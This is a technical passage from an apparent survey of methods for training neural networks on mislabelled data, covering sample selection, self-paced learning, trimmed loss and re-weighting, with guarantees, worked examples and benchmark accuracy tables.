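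RSL also keeps fewer examples than the corruption rate implies are correctly labeled. For a class with corruption rate η, it keeps a fraction equal to the larger of 1 − (1 + β)η and (1 − β)(1 − η), with β = 0.2 by default. At η = 40%, it keeps 52% instead of 60%, which discards some correctly labeled examples in order to keep fewer mislabeled ones. Another adjustment stops classes with clean labels from dominating the selected set.

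### Ranking within a batch or across the whole dataset

Co-teaching and JoCoR drop the same fraction of every batch, although the number of wrong labels varies between batches. Ranking the whole dataset instead nearly eliminates this error. At a 40% corruption rate, the number of wrong labels among 50,000 has a standard deviation of about 110, or 0.2 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points in a batch of 128.

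Dividing the data requires an extra pass through it in every epoch. Li, Socher and Hoi report that this took 17 of about 46 seconds per epoch. The division also goes out of date. *SemiNLL* (2020) notes that because DivideMix divides the data only once per epoch, the effects of a wrong division accumulate until the next one. Its variant divides each batch separately, but then has to fit the two curves to far fewer losses.

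Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, combine current losses with a threshold based on the whole dataset. Their method, Jo-SNC, scores each example by how closely the prediction matches the label, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions. If p is the probability of the given label, and the label is a plain one with no smoothing, the score works out as

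$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+p)\log_2(1+p)-p\log_2 p\right]$$

Jo-SNC's score rises from 0 to 1 as p, the predicted probability of the given label, rises from 0 to 1, so it ranks examples in the same order as cross-entropy. Because the score is bounded, a few very large losses can't distort an average. During each epoch, Jo-SNC records the mean score for each labelled class, without an extra pass over the data, and uses it to update a slowly moving threshold for that class. In the next epoch, it compares each example with the threshold for its class, so it filters out more examples from a noisy batch.

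The threshold follows the class average, so some examples will score below it even in a class with no wrong labels. One that does can still count as clean if its ten nearest neighbours in the network's feature space all share its label and have a high average score.

Sun and colleagues tested the thresholds on 80 classes of CIFAR-100, adding images from the other 20 classes under wrong labels. With 40% asymmetric noise, a hand-set threshold schedule gave 57.7% test accuracy, a single threshold based on the mean score gave 60.1%, and separate thresholds for each class gave 63.1%. The hand-set schedule also used a threshold rather than selecting a fixed fraction of each batch, so the experiment doesn't show how much ranking within batches hurts accuracy. The results do support treating classes separately, as RSL does.

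### Accuracy from 2018 to 2021

Each method's original paper used a different network, so their main results are hard to compare. Gui and colleagues ran several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Except in the second column, each figure comes from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy.

| Noise | Ordinary training, last epoch | Ordinary training, best epoch | Co-teaching | JoCoR | RSL | RSL with rejected images reused |
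|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50% | 55.2 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| Symmetric, 70% | 33.0 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 56.1 | 83.2 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 89.3 |
| Structured, 40% | 75.8 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 91.2 |

Every method in the table looks strong compared with the last epoch of ordinary training. Compared with the best epoch, Co-teaching is level in one row and clearly worse in three, while JoCoR is ahead in three rows, though by less than half a point in one of them. Stopping ordinary training at the right time therefore achieves much of what these two filters do. The filters' advantage is that accuracy holds up better if training continues. Under 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching still scored 85.1% at its last epoch.

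RSL beats the best epoch of ordinary training in all four rows, by 1.3 to 4.1 points. Reusing the rejected images without changing the selection adds another 2.5 to 9.3 points, and the gain is largest where the filter rejects the most images. The DivideMix paper also reported a large gain in 2020. In its tests on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, DivideMix finished at 94.4% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training.

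By May 2026, *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) had raised the figure for 50% symmetric noise to 96.0%, which leaves little room for improvement on this benchmark.

### Results on real label errors

Web data is a harder test, because labels go wrong in irregular ways and some images belong to none of the classes. The usual benchmark is a subset of WebVision, about 66,000 images that researchers collected through Google searches for 50 categories. These scores all come from the same type of network, Inception-ResNet-v2:

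| Method | Year | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 58.2 |
| Co-teaching | 2018 | 63.6 |
| DivideMix | 2020 | 77.3 |
| RSL with rejected images reused | 2021 | 66.6 |
| Jo-SNC | 2026 | 82.6 |

Jo-SNC scores highest in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, about three points above the next method with this network. They also report that Jo-SNC scores 88.0% on Food-101N, a set of web food photographs with roughly 20% of labels wrong, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training.

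Better selection explains only part of this progress. In Sun and colleagues' 80-class test with 50% symmetric noise, training only on the examples selected as clean gave 56.1% accuracy. Adding the rejected images raised it to 56.8%. Further terms that reward consistent predictions and features, both across altered copies of an image and between similar images, raised it to 62.9%.

Gains were smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs labelled from the surrounding text on shopping sites. DivideMix reached 74.8% accuracy in 2020, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training. JoCoR, using a smaller network, reached 70.3%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training.

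Methods that do well on synthetic noise don't always do well on real labeling errors. Animal-10N contains images of ten easily confused animals, with about 8% of labels wrong. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* reaches 84.3% accuracy on this dataset and reports that several methods with strong results on synthetic noise do worse, perhaps because their designers tuned them to that kind of noise. Jo-SNC reaches 86.2%.

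CIFAR-10N, the source of the human annotations mentioned earlier, allows a more controlled test because the true labels are known. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary training reaches 85.1% accuracy with the majority-vote labels, 9% of which are wrong, and 61.8% with the worst labels, 40% of which are wrong. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss that gives less weight to badly fitted labels, raises accuracy with the worst labels to 75.3% without selecting examples.

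Choosing a fixed training subset once, using measurements from a whole training run, also works on these labels. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares rules for choosing the subset. The rule that performed best on the worst labels averages, over training, the margin between the labelled class's score and the highest score of any other class. It selected an almost clean subset, and training on that subset gave 76.9% accuracy. These results come from simple methods and are not the best possible on CIFAR-10N.

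### Choosing the settings without clean labels

All these methods have settings that depend on the noise:

| Method | Corruption rate | Warm-up | Other main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | Assumed known | Keep rate falls over 10 epochs | Shape of the schedule |
| JoCoR | Assumed known | Keep rate falls over 10 epochs, or 5 on Clothing1M | Agreement weight λ |
| DivideMix | Estimated by the mixture | 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, 30 on CIFAR-100, 1 on web data | Weight on guessed labels, cut-off |
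| RSL | Assumed known, for each class | A full training run | Safety margin β, class balance |
| Jo-SNC | Replaced by class thresholds | 10 epochs on CIFAR, 5 on web data | Loss weights, label smoothing, speed of the thresholds |

Some settings in DivideMix and Jo-SNC were chosen according to the corruption rate, though neither method appears to need that rate as an input. For DivideMix, Li, Socher and Hoi used a small validation set to choose the weight on guessed labels. On CIFAR-10, this weight ranged from 0 at 20% symmetric noise to 50 at 90%. For Jo-SNC, Sun and colleagues made the thresholds move faster at 80% noise than at 20%. Someone with a new dataset would have to guess the noise level to copy either choice.

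Wei and colleagues tuned λ on clean validation labels. When the validation labels are noisy too, they suggest using only the validation examples with a low loss. This is partly circular, since it evaluates a filter on examples chosen by the same criterion.

A noisy validation set can still be informative, because moderate symmetric noise doesn't change which classifier scores best on average. But the noise multiplies differences in accuracy by 1 − ε − ε/(K − 1). With ten classes and 40% noise, a true difference of 10 points between two settings shrinks to 5.6 points. With 45% pair-flip noise, it shrinks to 1 point if the classifiers' errors also go to the paired class. On 5,000 validation images, the sampling error of a single accuracy is about 0.7 points, so small improvements would be hard to detect.

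As for the corruption rate, Gui and colleagues mention checking a random sample of labels by hand. At a true rate of 40%, 500 checked labels give an estimate with a standard error of about 2 points. Another option is to count how often an early network disagrees with the given labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tried this with a pretrained image network on a sample of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with human labels:

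| True share of wrong labels | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |

Counting the labels the network disagrees with early in training gives a very accurate estimate of how many are wrong here, but the count includes the network's own mistakes. On CIFAR-100 with entirely correct labels, the network disagreed with 8.8% of them after two epochs. Waiting too long is worse, because the network fits the wrong labels and their loss falls. Once the network had fitted the noisiest human labels on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one only 73% to 76% of the time.

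### No proof about the final network

None of the papers that introduced these five methods proves anything about the accuracy of the final network. *Co-teaching* explicitly leaves theory to future work, as do Wei and colleagues. The ranking theorem of Gui and colleagues assumes a network close to the ideal one for all the noisy data. Once a filter starts removing examples, the network minimises a different loss, and the theorem no longer applies to it. RSL comes closest to satisfying the assumption, because its first network trains on all the examples. But RSL ranks examples by losses averaged over the whole run, including epochs in which the network is far from the ideal one, and no theorem covers the second round of training on the selected examples.

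## Self-paced learning and the trimmed loss

Self-paced learning and loss trimming also train on low-loss examples, but each starts from an explicit objective, so they are easier to analyse than the methods in the last section. For linear models, trimming has some of the strongest guarantees for learning with corrupted labels.

### Choosing examples and fitting them in turn

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, developed the method for models with hidden variables. An example is a car detector trained on photographs whose labels give the presence of a car but not its position. Training often gets stuck at a poor solution in such models, so they proposed starting with easy examples and gradually adding harder ones. Each example i has a weight $v_i$ of 0 or 1, and training minimises over the weights and the parameters together:

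$$\min_{\theta,\;v\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n v_i$$

The full objective also has a penalty on large parameters. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold θ fixed and choose the weights. Including example i changes the total by $\ell_i-\lambda$, so the best weight is 1 if the loss is below λ and 0 if it is above.
2. Hold the weights fixed and fit θ to the selected examples.

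Kumar and colleagues set the first threshold so that it admitted more than half of the examples but not all. They then multiplied it by 1.3 each round until it admitted every example. The last round is therefore ordinary training on all the data, and their guarantee is the usual one, that training reaches a local minimum or a saddle point of the ordinary objective.

Their experiments tested whether this order helps training avoid poor solutions. One task was to predict whether a DNA sequence binds to a given protein. For one of five proteins, the standard algorithm tended to get stuck, and self-paced learning cut the average test error from 35.4% to 30.8%. For the other four, the error changed by less than one percentage point.

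If self-paced learning runs its full schedule on data with corrupted labels, the last rounds train on every wrong label. To work as a filter, it has to stop raising λ while the threshold still excludes most of the wrong labels.

### The hidden objective

For fixed parameters, the best choice of $v_i$ contributes either $\ell_i-\lambda$ or zero, whichever is lower. That equals $\min(\ell_i,\lambda)-\lambda$. The constant −λ doesn't affect which parameters are best, so for a fixed threshold self-paced learning tries to minimise

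$$G_\lambda(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n \min\big(\ell_i(\theta),\,\lambda\big)$$

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, derived this hidden objective in a way that also covers weights between 0 and 1. They integrate the function that maps a loss to its weight, from zero up to the current loss. For the 0/1 rule, the integral rises with the loss up to λ and stays at λ for larger losses.

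The cap explains the method's resistance to outliers. With λ = 1, an example with a loss of 0.5 counts in full. A mislabelled image with a loss of 3.1 adds 1 to the objective and would still add 1 if its loss rose to 10, so it has no effect on the gradient. A difficult but correctly labelled image with a loss above 1 also has no effect.

Meng and colleagues also show that the alternating steps never raise the hidden objective. The capped loss is a concave function of the original loss, so its graph never rises above its tangents. Choosing the weights amounts to replacing each capped loss with its tangent at the current loss, whose slope is the weight. Refitting then lowers the sum of the tangents. This sum equals the hidden objective at the old parameters and is never below it elsewhere, so the hidden objective can't go up.

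### Convergence to a critical point

An objective that never rises can still level off at a bad solution. Ma, Liu and Meng proved in *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) that, for a fixed λ, if the parameters keep returning arbitrarily close to a point, that point is a critical point of the hidden objective, where its slope is zero.

Their theorem requires the weight to change continuously with the loss, so it doesn't cover the original 0/1 rule, where the weight jumps at λ. It also requires each refit to reach the global minimum of the weighted loss, either exactly or with errors that have a finite sum over all rounds. SGD on a deep network has no general guarantee of doing either.

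Even where the theorem applies, a critical point can be useless. Suppose an example's weight falls linearly from 1 at zero loss to 0 at a loss of λ = 2, and all the parameters of a ten-class network are zero. The network gives every class a probability of 0.1, so every example has a loss of 2.3 and a weight of zero. The hidden objective is flat there and the penalty on large parameters is at its minimum, so the untrained network is a critical point and the algorithm never leaves it. A sensible starting threshold would avoid this case, but the theorem doesn't rule out less obvious ones.

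Raising the threshold gradually may help. In *Self-Paced Learning*, Fan, He and colleagues (2016) used smooth weights on a synthetic matrix problem and found that a rising threshold did better than every fixed value they tried.

### The trimmed loss

Self-paced learning fixes the threshold and lets the number of selected examples vary. Trimming fixes the number. For a keep rate α, the trimmed loss is the sum of the lowest αn losses:

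$$L_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta)$$

The idea dates back to at least 1805, when Legendre, in his work on least squares, recommended rejecting the equations with unacceptably large errors and solving for the unknowns with the rest (quoted in Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015, *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*).

Finding the exact minimum of the trimmed loss is computationally hard even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, therefore alternate, much as in self-paced learning:

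1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Keep the αn examples with the lowest loss.
3. Refit the model to those examples only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

If each refit finds the best parameters for the kept examples, the trimmed loss falls or stays the same in every round.

### A guarantee for linear regression

Shen and Sanghavi prove a recovery guarantee for this procedure with squared loss. A clean label is a weighted sum of d fixed features plus random noise, $y=\phi(x)^\top\theta^\star+e$, where the noise has typical size σ. An adversary may replace the weighted sum with anything in a corrupted label, but can't change the features. With high probability, each round then satisfies

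$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|\theta_t-\theta^\star\|\;+\;c_1\sigma\;+\;c_2\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on the features. The last term is written for features of ordinary size. The theorem has three main conditions.

The clean share, 1 − ε, must exceed a constant that also depends on the features. Shen and Sanghavi don't give its value, but it comes from a condition in their proof. For the error to halve, all the kept examples together must constrain the parameters at least 4√2 ≈ 5.7 times as strongly as the corrupted examples among them.

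The fraction of examples kept must be smaller than the fraction that are clean. There are then more clean examples than places in the kept set, so each corrupted example that is kept can be paired with a clean one that is left out and has at least as high a loss. The clean example's loss depends only on the noise and on how far the current parameters are from the true ones, so it limits how badly the kept corrupted label can fit. This limit tightens as the estimate improves.

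Every large subset of examples must be well conditioned, meaning that changing the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the predictions on that subset. In the white cat example, a filter that removes all the white cats leaves no examples to determine the weight on a "white fur" feature. The condition must hold for every large subset because the adversary can influence which examples the filter drops. For typical random features, it holds once n is somewhat larger than d.

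Under these conditions, the error roughly halves each round until it reaches a floor. If the initial error is 8 and the two noise terms add up to 0.1, the bound falls to 4.1, 2.15 and 1.18 in the first three rounds and approaches 0.2.

More data shrinks the last term but not $c_1\sigma$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency, i.e. that the estimate approaches the true parameters as the data set grows. In Shen and Sanghavi's simulations with large noise, the error also stopped improving as they added data, so the limitation isn't just a weakness of the proof.

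### Exact recovery and near-optimal error

Bhatia and colleagues had already analysed the same alternation for linear regression, calling it hard thresholding. Their adversary sees all the inputs, the true parameters and the noise before choosing which labels to change and by how much. If the clean labels have no noise, the algorithm still recovers the true parameters exactly, and the error bound shrinks by a constant factor each round.

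The proof covers Gaussian inputs and corruption rates below 1/65, or about 1.5%. No method can succeed when half or more of the labels are corrupted, because the adversary can make half of them follow a different set of parameters. In simulations, the algorithm recovered the parameters with 40% of labels corrupted, and with up to 70% corrupted in one experiment with few relevant features. But these simulations corrupted random examples by random amounts, which is much milder than the adversarial corruption in the theorem.

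When the clean labels are noisy, the error bounds of Bhatia and colleagues and of Shen and Sanghavi are proportional to σ, even if only a tiny share of the labels is corrupted. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, improved this to

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\| = O\big(\sigma\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

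No method can do better than a constant times σε. At a corruption rate of 1%, ε log(1/ε) is 0.046, so, ignoring constants, the guarantee for trimming is within a factor of five of the best possible against an adversary who inspects the whole sample before changing any labels.

Awasthi and colleagues also cover models in which the label is a count or a number of successes in m trials. When m = 1, the latter is logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Their algorithm first drops the share ε of examples with the largest labels, then alternates between selecting the examples the model fits best and refitting the model to them. The theorems require ε to be below a small constant, inputs without heavy tails, and a number of examples that grows with d/ε².

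Awasthi and colleagues first prove that the algorithm stops at an approximate stationary point of the trimmed problem, then that every such point is close to the true parameters. The second step relies on the structure of the model. Removing any small share of the clean examples barely changes their averages, so the remaining clean examples still pull strongly towards the true parameters. Corrupted examples can offset that pull only if they fit at least as well as the clean ones that the filter dropped.

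### A case where trimming makes things worse

All of these theorems limit the corruption rate, and a small example shows why. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean from 100 values, using squared loss. Of the 60 clean values, 30 lie at −3 and 30 at +3, so their mean is 0. An adversary has set the other 40 to +4. The mean of all 100 values is 1.6, and trimming starts from there with a keep rate of 60%:

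| Round | Estimate | Loss at −3 | Loss at +3 | Loss at +4 | Values kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 21.16 | 1.96 | 5.76 | 30 at +3, 30 at +4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 42.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60 of the 70 positive values |

The first round discards every clean value at −3 and moves the estimate to 3.5. The positive values are then tied in loss. Depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie, the estimate stays at 3.5 or ends at 3.67. Either way, its error is more than twice that of the plain mean.

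A better search algorithm would not help, because the trimmed loss is much lower at a wrong estimate than at the true mean. Its lowest possible value is 13.3, at an estimate of 3.67, where the kept set contains all 40 corrupted values and 20 clean ones. At the true mean of 0, the trimmed loss is 540. Keeping fewer values doesn't help much either. Starting from 1.6, keeping 50 values leads to an estimate of 3.4, and keeping 40 leads to 3.25.

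At the true mean, though, the losses separate the two groups perfectly, because every clean value has a loss of 9 and every corrupted one a loss of 16. If the filter starts from any estimate below 0.5, it keeps exactly the 60 clean values, and its estimate reaches 0 in one round. The plain mean is too far from the true mean to be a starting point that works.

Larger corruptions would have done less harm. If the adversary had set the 40 values to +100, the plain mean would have been 40, and the 60 values nearest to it would all have been clean. In simulations by Bhatia and colleagues, recovery also improved as the corruptions grew.

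The example strains several conditions of the theorems:

- **Clean share.** Each value constrains the mean equally, so the 5.7-to-1 requirement in Shen and Sanghavi's proof allows at most 14 corrupted values out of 100. The condition that Bhatia and colleagues use for noisy labels allows five. The data contain 40.
- **Noise.** The clean values lie 3 away from their mean, so σ is 3. A guarantee with an error floor proportional to σ would say little here even if its other conditions held.
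- **Keep rate.** A keep rate of 60% equals the clean share, whereas Shen and Sanghavi require a lower one.
- **Identification.** Shen and Sanghavi also prove a result about the exact minimiser of the trimmed loss, which assumes that the true parameters have the lowest expected trimmed loss. Here they don't.

As in the earlier argument with two possible labelling rules, the data fit another explanation equally well, in which the clean values are the 40 at +4 and 20 of those at +3, with a mean of 3.67. The failure is therefore not specific to trimming. Poor conditioning does not cause it either, since any large subset determines the mean as well as any other of the same size.

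### Stepping on the lowest-loss example

Refitting a model every round takes a lot of computation. *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust* (Shah, Wu and Sanghavi, 2020) builds the selection into SGD instead. At each step, the method draws k examples at random, computes their losses and uses only the gradient of the one with the lowest loss. With k = 1, this is ordinary SGD.

Near the true parameters, corrupted examples have the highest losses, so the method uses one only when all k draws are corrupted. The probability of that is $\varepsilon^k$. Near a wrong solution that fits the corrupted examples, they have the lowest losses, and the method uses one unless all k draws are clean. At a corruption rate of 40%, the probabilities are:

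| k | Step uses a corrupted example, near the true parameters | Step uses a corrupted example, near a solution that fits them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 6% | 78% |

A larger k therefore helps once the parameters are nearly right and does harm when they are far off.

The analysis assumes that the losses are convex and share the same minimum value, and that their sum curves upwards in every direction even after any k examples are removed. In the setting with outliers that Shah and colleagues study most closely, the true parameters fit every clean example exactly. The expected step follows the gradient of a hidden objective that is non-convex even when no examples are corrupted. In that case, the true parameters are its only stationary point, but corrupted examples can add bad local minima.

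For one parameter and squared losses, with all the corrupted examples centred on the same wrong value, Shah and colleagues give a condition that excludes the bad minima from any starting point:

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k \;<\; \frac{1}{1+\kappa^{3/2}}$$

Here κ is the steepness of the steepest loss curve divided by that of the shallowest. When κ = 1, the condition allows a corruption rate of up to 29% for k = 2 and 21% for k = 3. When κ = 4, these limits fall to about 6% and 4%. The 100 values above fail the condition even in the best case, since the left side is 64% for k = 2 and the right side is 50%. With more than one parameter, a single corrupted example much farther away than the others can violate the corresponding condition.

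The method's remaining error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^k$ within a region around the true parameters where every clean example has a lower loss than every corrupted one. For a small enough $\varepsilon$ and a large enough $k$, the method ends closer to the true parameters than ordinary SGD does. Removing the error completely requires $k$ to exceed the number of corrupted examples, so with 50,000 examples and a corruption rate of 10%, each step requires computing at least 5,001 losses.

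### When a network learns its own features

Shen and Sanghavi note that the features φ in their linear theorem can be the output of a deep network's last hidden layer, provided the earlier layers stay fixed. The theorem then covers a final linear layer trained with squared loss. If the earlier layers are trained too, the proof fails at the refitting step.

In linear regression, refitting on a large subset determines the parameters, apart from the effects of noise and any remaining corrupted labels. The proof divides by the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi_S^\top\Phi_S$, where the rows of $\Phi_S$ are the features of the kept examples. This eigenvalue measures how strongly those examples determine the parameters.

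In a network with more parameters than data, the corresponding eigenvalue is zero, and dividing by it makes the bound infinite. The Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1.6 million parameters, but 50,000 training images with ten class scores each can constrain small parameter changes in at most 500,000 independent directions. In the remaining 1.1 million or more directions, the parameters can move slightly with almost no effect on the training scores, though scores on new images may change. The features also change from round to round, so a condition that holds for the initial features may fail later.

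The counting argument that pairs corrupted examples with clean ones still holds, but for a deep network it no longer limits the harm. A well-conditioned linear model can fit a wrong label well only if the label is close to what the model predicts from the pattern shared by the other examples. A network can also fit a wrong label by memorising it, even when the label contradicts that pattern.

The trimmed loss also stops being informative when a network can fit all the labels. Such a network can fit any subset, so its trimmed loss can be near zero even if the kept set contains every corrupted example. There is no reason for a deep network's stationary points to be equally good, as Awasthi and colleagues prove they are for their models. The two copies of ResNet18 described earlier both fitted all the correct training labels, but their test accuracy differed widely.

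If trimming works in a deep network, the reason must therefore lie in the order in which the network learns, which the trimmed loss doesn't describe. Shen and Sanghavi's experiments on CIFAR-10 take advantage of that order. They restart the network from random parameters before every round, which erases anything it has memorised. They also stop the first four rounds early, so that the filter ranks examples before the network has fitted many of the wrong labels. Four rounds of full training follow. With a keep rate five points below the true clean share, test accuracy in per cent was:

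| Noise | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Training on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-flip, 10% | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| Symmetric, 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| Symmetric, 70% | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |

These gains are large, but a wide gap to clean training remains at high noise. Shen and Sanghavi also report success against backdoor attacks, in which a few training images carry a hidden mark and a wrong label.

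Accuracy also depends on the keep rate. On a small sample of MNIST with 40% pair-flip noise, keep rates 5, 10 and 15 points below the clean share gave 85.0%, 85.9% and 79.8% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for ordinary training. With 10% noise, keep rates 10 and 15 points below the clean share gave lower accuracy than ordinary training.

Lowest-loss SGD gave smaller gains on CIFAR-10 than trimming did. For neural networks, Shah and colleagues used a version that keeps a fixed 60% of each batch and has no restarts. Under pair-flip noise, it raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network from 72.3% to 77.8% at a corruption rate of 20%, but only from 52.4% to 53.6% at 40%. Training on the clean examples alone gave about 84.4% at both rates. The comparison with trimming is rough because the two papers used different networks, but restarts may still explain part of the difference, since they interrupt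 self-confirmation.

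## Re-weighting examples instead of dropping them

A filter gives each example a weight of zero or one. Re-weighting also allows values in between, so an example with a doubtful label can still influence training. Each training step then uses a weighted sum of the gradients, $\sum_i w_i\nabla_\theta\ell_i$. The weights can be computed from the loss, a small set of trusted labels, or known error rates.

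### Weights that fall as the loss rises

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, use a weight that falls in a straight line between two thresholds:

$$w(\ell)=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\ell-\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\right)\right)$$

With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 2, an example has full weight up to a loss of 0.5, half weight at 1.5 and zero weight from 2.5 upwards. In the earlier cat example with 40% symmetric noise, correct labels settled at a loss of 0.51 and wrong ones at 3.11, so their weights would be 0.995 and 0. Under pair-flip noise at the same rate, the wrong labels had a loss of only 0.92 and would get a weight of 0.79.

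As in self-paced learning, these weights imply an objective that limits how much each example can contribute. With the thresholds above, the limit is 1.5.

*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, Akarsh J. and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that applies a smooth weight to part of its objective. The weight is the predicted probability of the given label, adjusted for class frequency, then raised to a power of about 0.43 when there are ten classes. A probability of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.80, and one of 0.044 gives 0.26. The weight controls how strongly an example's features are pulled towards those of its labelled class, while a bounded loss handles classification. On three image datasets with unequal class sizes and 20% or 40% of labels wrong, the method's average error per class was 70.00%, compared with 72.32% for the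 best competitor. Akhtar and colleagues say that their theory gives no blanket guarantee under arbitrary label noise.

### A second network that sets the weights

Jiang and colleagues also train a second network, MentorNet, to choose the weights. Its inputs are an example's loss, the difference between that loss and a moving average, the label, and the stage of training. It learns from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with known true labels to predict whether a given label is correct, and its output becomes that example's weight. For the first fifth of training, the method drops examples at random instead.

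With a 101-layer network, accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69 | 18 | 45 |
| Self-paced learning | 85 | 28 | 55 |
| Fixed weight function | 77 | 33 | 56 |
| Learned weights | 89 | 49 | 68 |

The CIFAR-100 column is the fairest comparison, because the second network learned its weighting on CIFAR-10, without any true labels from CIFAR-100. With a much smaller image network, learned weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at 40% noise only from 73% to 76%. The smaller network reached just 83% training accuracy even on correct labels, so it probably had little capacity to memorise wrong ones.

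### Gradients that agree with a clean set

A more direct approach is to choose the weights that produce the best network, as judged on M trusted examples. This is a problem with two levels:

$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\qquad\qquad w^*=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_j^{\text{clean}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

An exact solution would require retraining the network after every change in the weights. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the full training run with a single trial step:

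1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted ones.
2. Write the parameters after a trial step as a function of the weights, $\hat\theta(w)=\theta-\alpha\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$.
3. Calculate how fast the trusted loss $L_{\text{clean}}$ would fall as each weight rises from zero. By the chain rule, this is

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta(w))}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=0}=\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)^\top\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

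4. Set negative values to zero, scale the rest to add up to one, and take the real step with these weights.

An example therefore gains weight when its gradient points in a similar direction to the trusted gradient. Suppose the network gives every photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.4 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck". The loss-layer gradient of a trusted cat is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3). A correctly labelled training image of a cat has the same gradient, and the dot product of the two is 0.54. If the image is labelled "truck", its gradient is (0.4, 0.3, −0.7) and the dot product is −0.36, so it gets no weight. For the last layer's gradients, the dot product is this value multiplied by the similarity between the two images' features. A trusted image therefore has little effect on the weights of images that don't resemble it.

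This rule can work even when wrong labels have low losses, but it depends on suitable trusted images. If a tenth of all cats are white, ten trusted cats chosen at random have a 35% chance of including no white ones. The weights on white cats labelled "dog" then depend on the features those cats share with other cats.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and 1,000 trusted images, the method raised test accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%, but random weights gave 86.1%. Ren and colleagues drew these weights from a normal distribution and set the negative ones to zero, without using the labels or the trusted images. They suggest that random weights discourage memorisation by acting as a strong regulariser. Most of the gain on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that the method can recognise wrong labels.

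In a harder test, all the wrong labels were from one class, and ten trusted images per class were available. Accuracy was 69.5% with random weights and 86.7% with learned weights. But stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the trusted images reached 85.2%, without the roughly threefold increase in training time that comes with learning the weights.

Ren and colleagues prove that the loss on the trusted examples never rises and that its gradient approaches zero, assuming smooth losses, bounded gradients, small steps and the use of every trusted example at each step. This guarantee covers the loss on 1,000 trusted images, not the loss over the whole training set with correct labels. Ordinary training on the trusted images alone can satisfy a similar guarantee, and in their experiment it gave 46.6% test accuracy.

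### A learned curve from loss to weight

The trial step produces new weights for every batch, and they can fluctuate widely. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of step to train a small network that computes a weight between 0 and 1 from the loss alone. The update tends to raise the weight for an example's loss value if the example's gradient agrees with the trusted gradient, and to lower it if they disagree.

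The method gives all examples with the same loss the same weight, so it can't distinguish a hard but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one with equal loss. The trusted images determine only the shape of the curve that maps loss to weight. Under 40% uniform noise, the learned weight fell steadily as the loss rose. On Clothing1M, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell, so moderately hard examples got the most weight.

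Shu and colleagues compared several methods with 1,000 trusted images. Flip noise here moves labels to either of two other classes, and the figures are test accuracy in per cent:

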